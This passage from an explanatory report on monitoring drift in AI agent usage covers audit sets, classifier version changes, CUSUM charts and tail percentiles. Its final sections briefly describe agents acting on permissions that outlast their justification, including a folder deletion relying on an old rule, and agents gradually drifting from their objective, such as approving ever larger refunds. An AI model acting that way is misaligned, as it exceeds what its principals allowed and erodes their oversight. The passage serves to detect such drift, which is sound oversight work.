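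The simplest test uses a fixed set of items that people have already labeled. As *Who Drifted* (2026) explains, the items and labels don't change, so a shift in the scores must come from the model that assigns them. In the example above, an audit set with 200 human-assisted sessions would go from about 10 false alarms to 20. Suppose 12 sessions changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The same totals from two separate samples of 200 would be weaker evidence, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

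Some labels change even when the classifier hasn't been updated. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that their classifier might allow six times out of ten and block the other four, which usually meant that its instructions were too vague. Running the old version twice on the audit set shows how many label changes to expect from this instability alone.

Agreement scores can miss a classifier change that shifts the measured share of automated sessions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends freezing an audit set at the start of a study and tracking kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. In its example, a fall from 0.61 to 0.58 passes, but a fall to 0.53 triggers a warning. Suppose a classifier update raises sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.85 and lowers specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. On an audit set with equal numbers of automated and non-automated sessions,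 kappa stays at 0.75. But if 10 percent of sessions in actual use are automated, the measured share rises from 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Anyone monitoring an automated share should therefore track sensitivity and specificity separately.

Another remedy is to run the old and new classifiers on the same logs, as Appel and colleagues did with their August 2025 conversations. Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 to label the November conversations, and measured automation fell from 49 to 45 percent. The fall would look real if Sonnet 4.5 also found 49 percent in the August conversations, but the change of classifier could explain all of it if Sonnet 4.5 found 45. Retention rules may force a company to delete old conversations before the next model arrives, so it should run both classifiers for a few weeks at every switch.

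A fixed set also goes out of date. If users bring a new kind of task that the classifier handles badly, its accuracy on the old items won't change, so the problem will show up only in freshly labelled sessions. The set can also exaggerate a change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the newer Gemma model was stricter on specially constructed test items, but the effect was weaker in the main pool. If the company redefines its categories, people have to relabel the set, as Cursor's team did with its own test cases, or they will be grading the new classifier against the old definition.

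### Adding up small changes with a CUSUM chart

Weekly figures are noisy, so a small lasting rise can go unnoticed for months if analysts judge each week separately. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess from week to week:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's share − baseline − allowance)

Suppose the automated share has averaged 20 percent, with a weekly standard deviation of one percentage point, and the company wants to detect a lasting rise of one point.

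1. Set the baseline at 20 percent.
2. Set the allowance at half the rise to be detected, or 0.5 points.
3. Start the sum at zero, update it each week, and raise an alarm when it passes 4.

| Week | Share | Share minus 20.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.6% | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 20.9% | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 21.4% | +0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 20.8% | +0.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 21.6% | +1.1 | 2.7 |
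| 7 | 21.2% | +0.7 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 21.9% | +1.4 | 4.8 |

The alarm comes in week 8, although no single week reached 22 percent. The sum last rose above zero in week 3, so the change probably began around then. The analyst can compare that date with the dates of model releases, default changes and classifier updates.

If the weekly errors are independent and normally distributed, these settings detect a one-point rise after about eight weeks on average, while waiting for a single week above 23 percent would take about 44 weeks. They also produce more false alarms, roughly one every six years instead of one every 14. The baseline has to stay fixed, because recalculating it every month would gradually absorb slow drift into it.

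A CUSUM alarm on the automated share doesn't identify the cause, but a second chart that tracks the classifier's errors on the fixed audit set narrows the possibilities. If both charts raise an alarm, the classifier is the first thing to check. If only the first chart does, the cause is more likely to be a change in the users, the tasks, the agent or the product.

### Why the longest runs can change first

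The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length while the median hardly moved. Usually only a few people try a new way of working at first, so they can lengthen the longest turns without changing the median. Suppose 0.2 percent of turns grow from one minute to an hour. The median stays the same and the average rises by only seven seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rises to at least an hour, because more than one turn in a thousand now lasts that long.

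The same sensitivity makes these figures easy to misread. If newcomers who never run long tasks double the number of turns, the 99.9th percentile of all turns becomes the 99.8th percentile of established users' turns, so it falls even if those users change nothing. Claude Code's growth could have lowered it in this way after mid-January. The share of turns that last more than 30 minutes is a useful addition to the percentile because it can be tracked on a CUSUM chart and, unlike a percentile, split with Kitagawa's method.

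### Drift inside and outside the log

Usage logs are best for detecting drift in what people type or click. If the same users make fewer corrections on the same kinds of task, and the classifier and default settings haven't changed, those users are very probably steering the agent less.

Better logs could also reveal drift that occurs without people making any new decision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents, including 44 in which an agent's permission lasted longer or reached further than its original conditions justified. Deleting the build folder in the invoice example carried a similar risk, because the deletion relied on a rule the developer had saved weeks before. If the log recorded when the user created each rule, an analyst could track how many actions relied on permissions more than, say, 90 days old.

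Other drift is visible only in accumulated results, not in any single exchange. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes agents whose decisions gradually moved away from their assigned objective in this way. For example, a customer-service agent might approve slightly larger refunds every month, each within its limit. A classifier would label every session the same way, but the company's accounts would show the increase.

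Detecting a decline in checking also requires evidence from outside the usage log, such as review records or repeated surveys. A manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that since auto mode arrived, employees no longer "have to monitor their agents for hours on end". This is one customer's account on Anthropic's own website, but the log would miss the change it describes, because watching an agent without giving it any input left no record even before auto mode.

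Usage logs cannot show why people stopped checking the agent's work. A developer who has tested the agent thoroughly and found it reliable may leave the same record as one who has fallen too far behind to read its output. The developer who has fallen behind needs more time or fewer delegated tasks, while the other may need no help.
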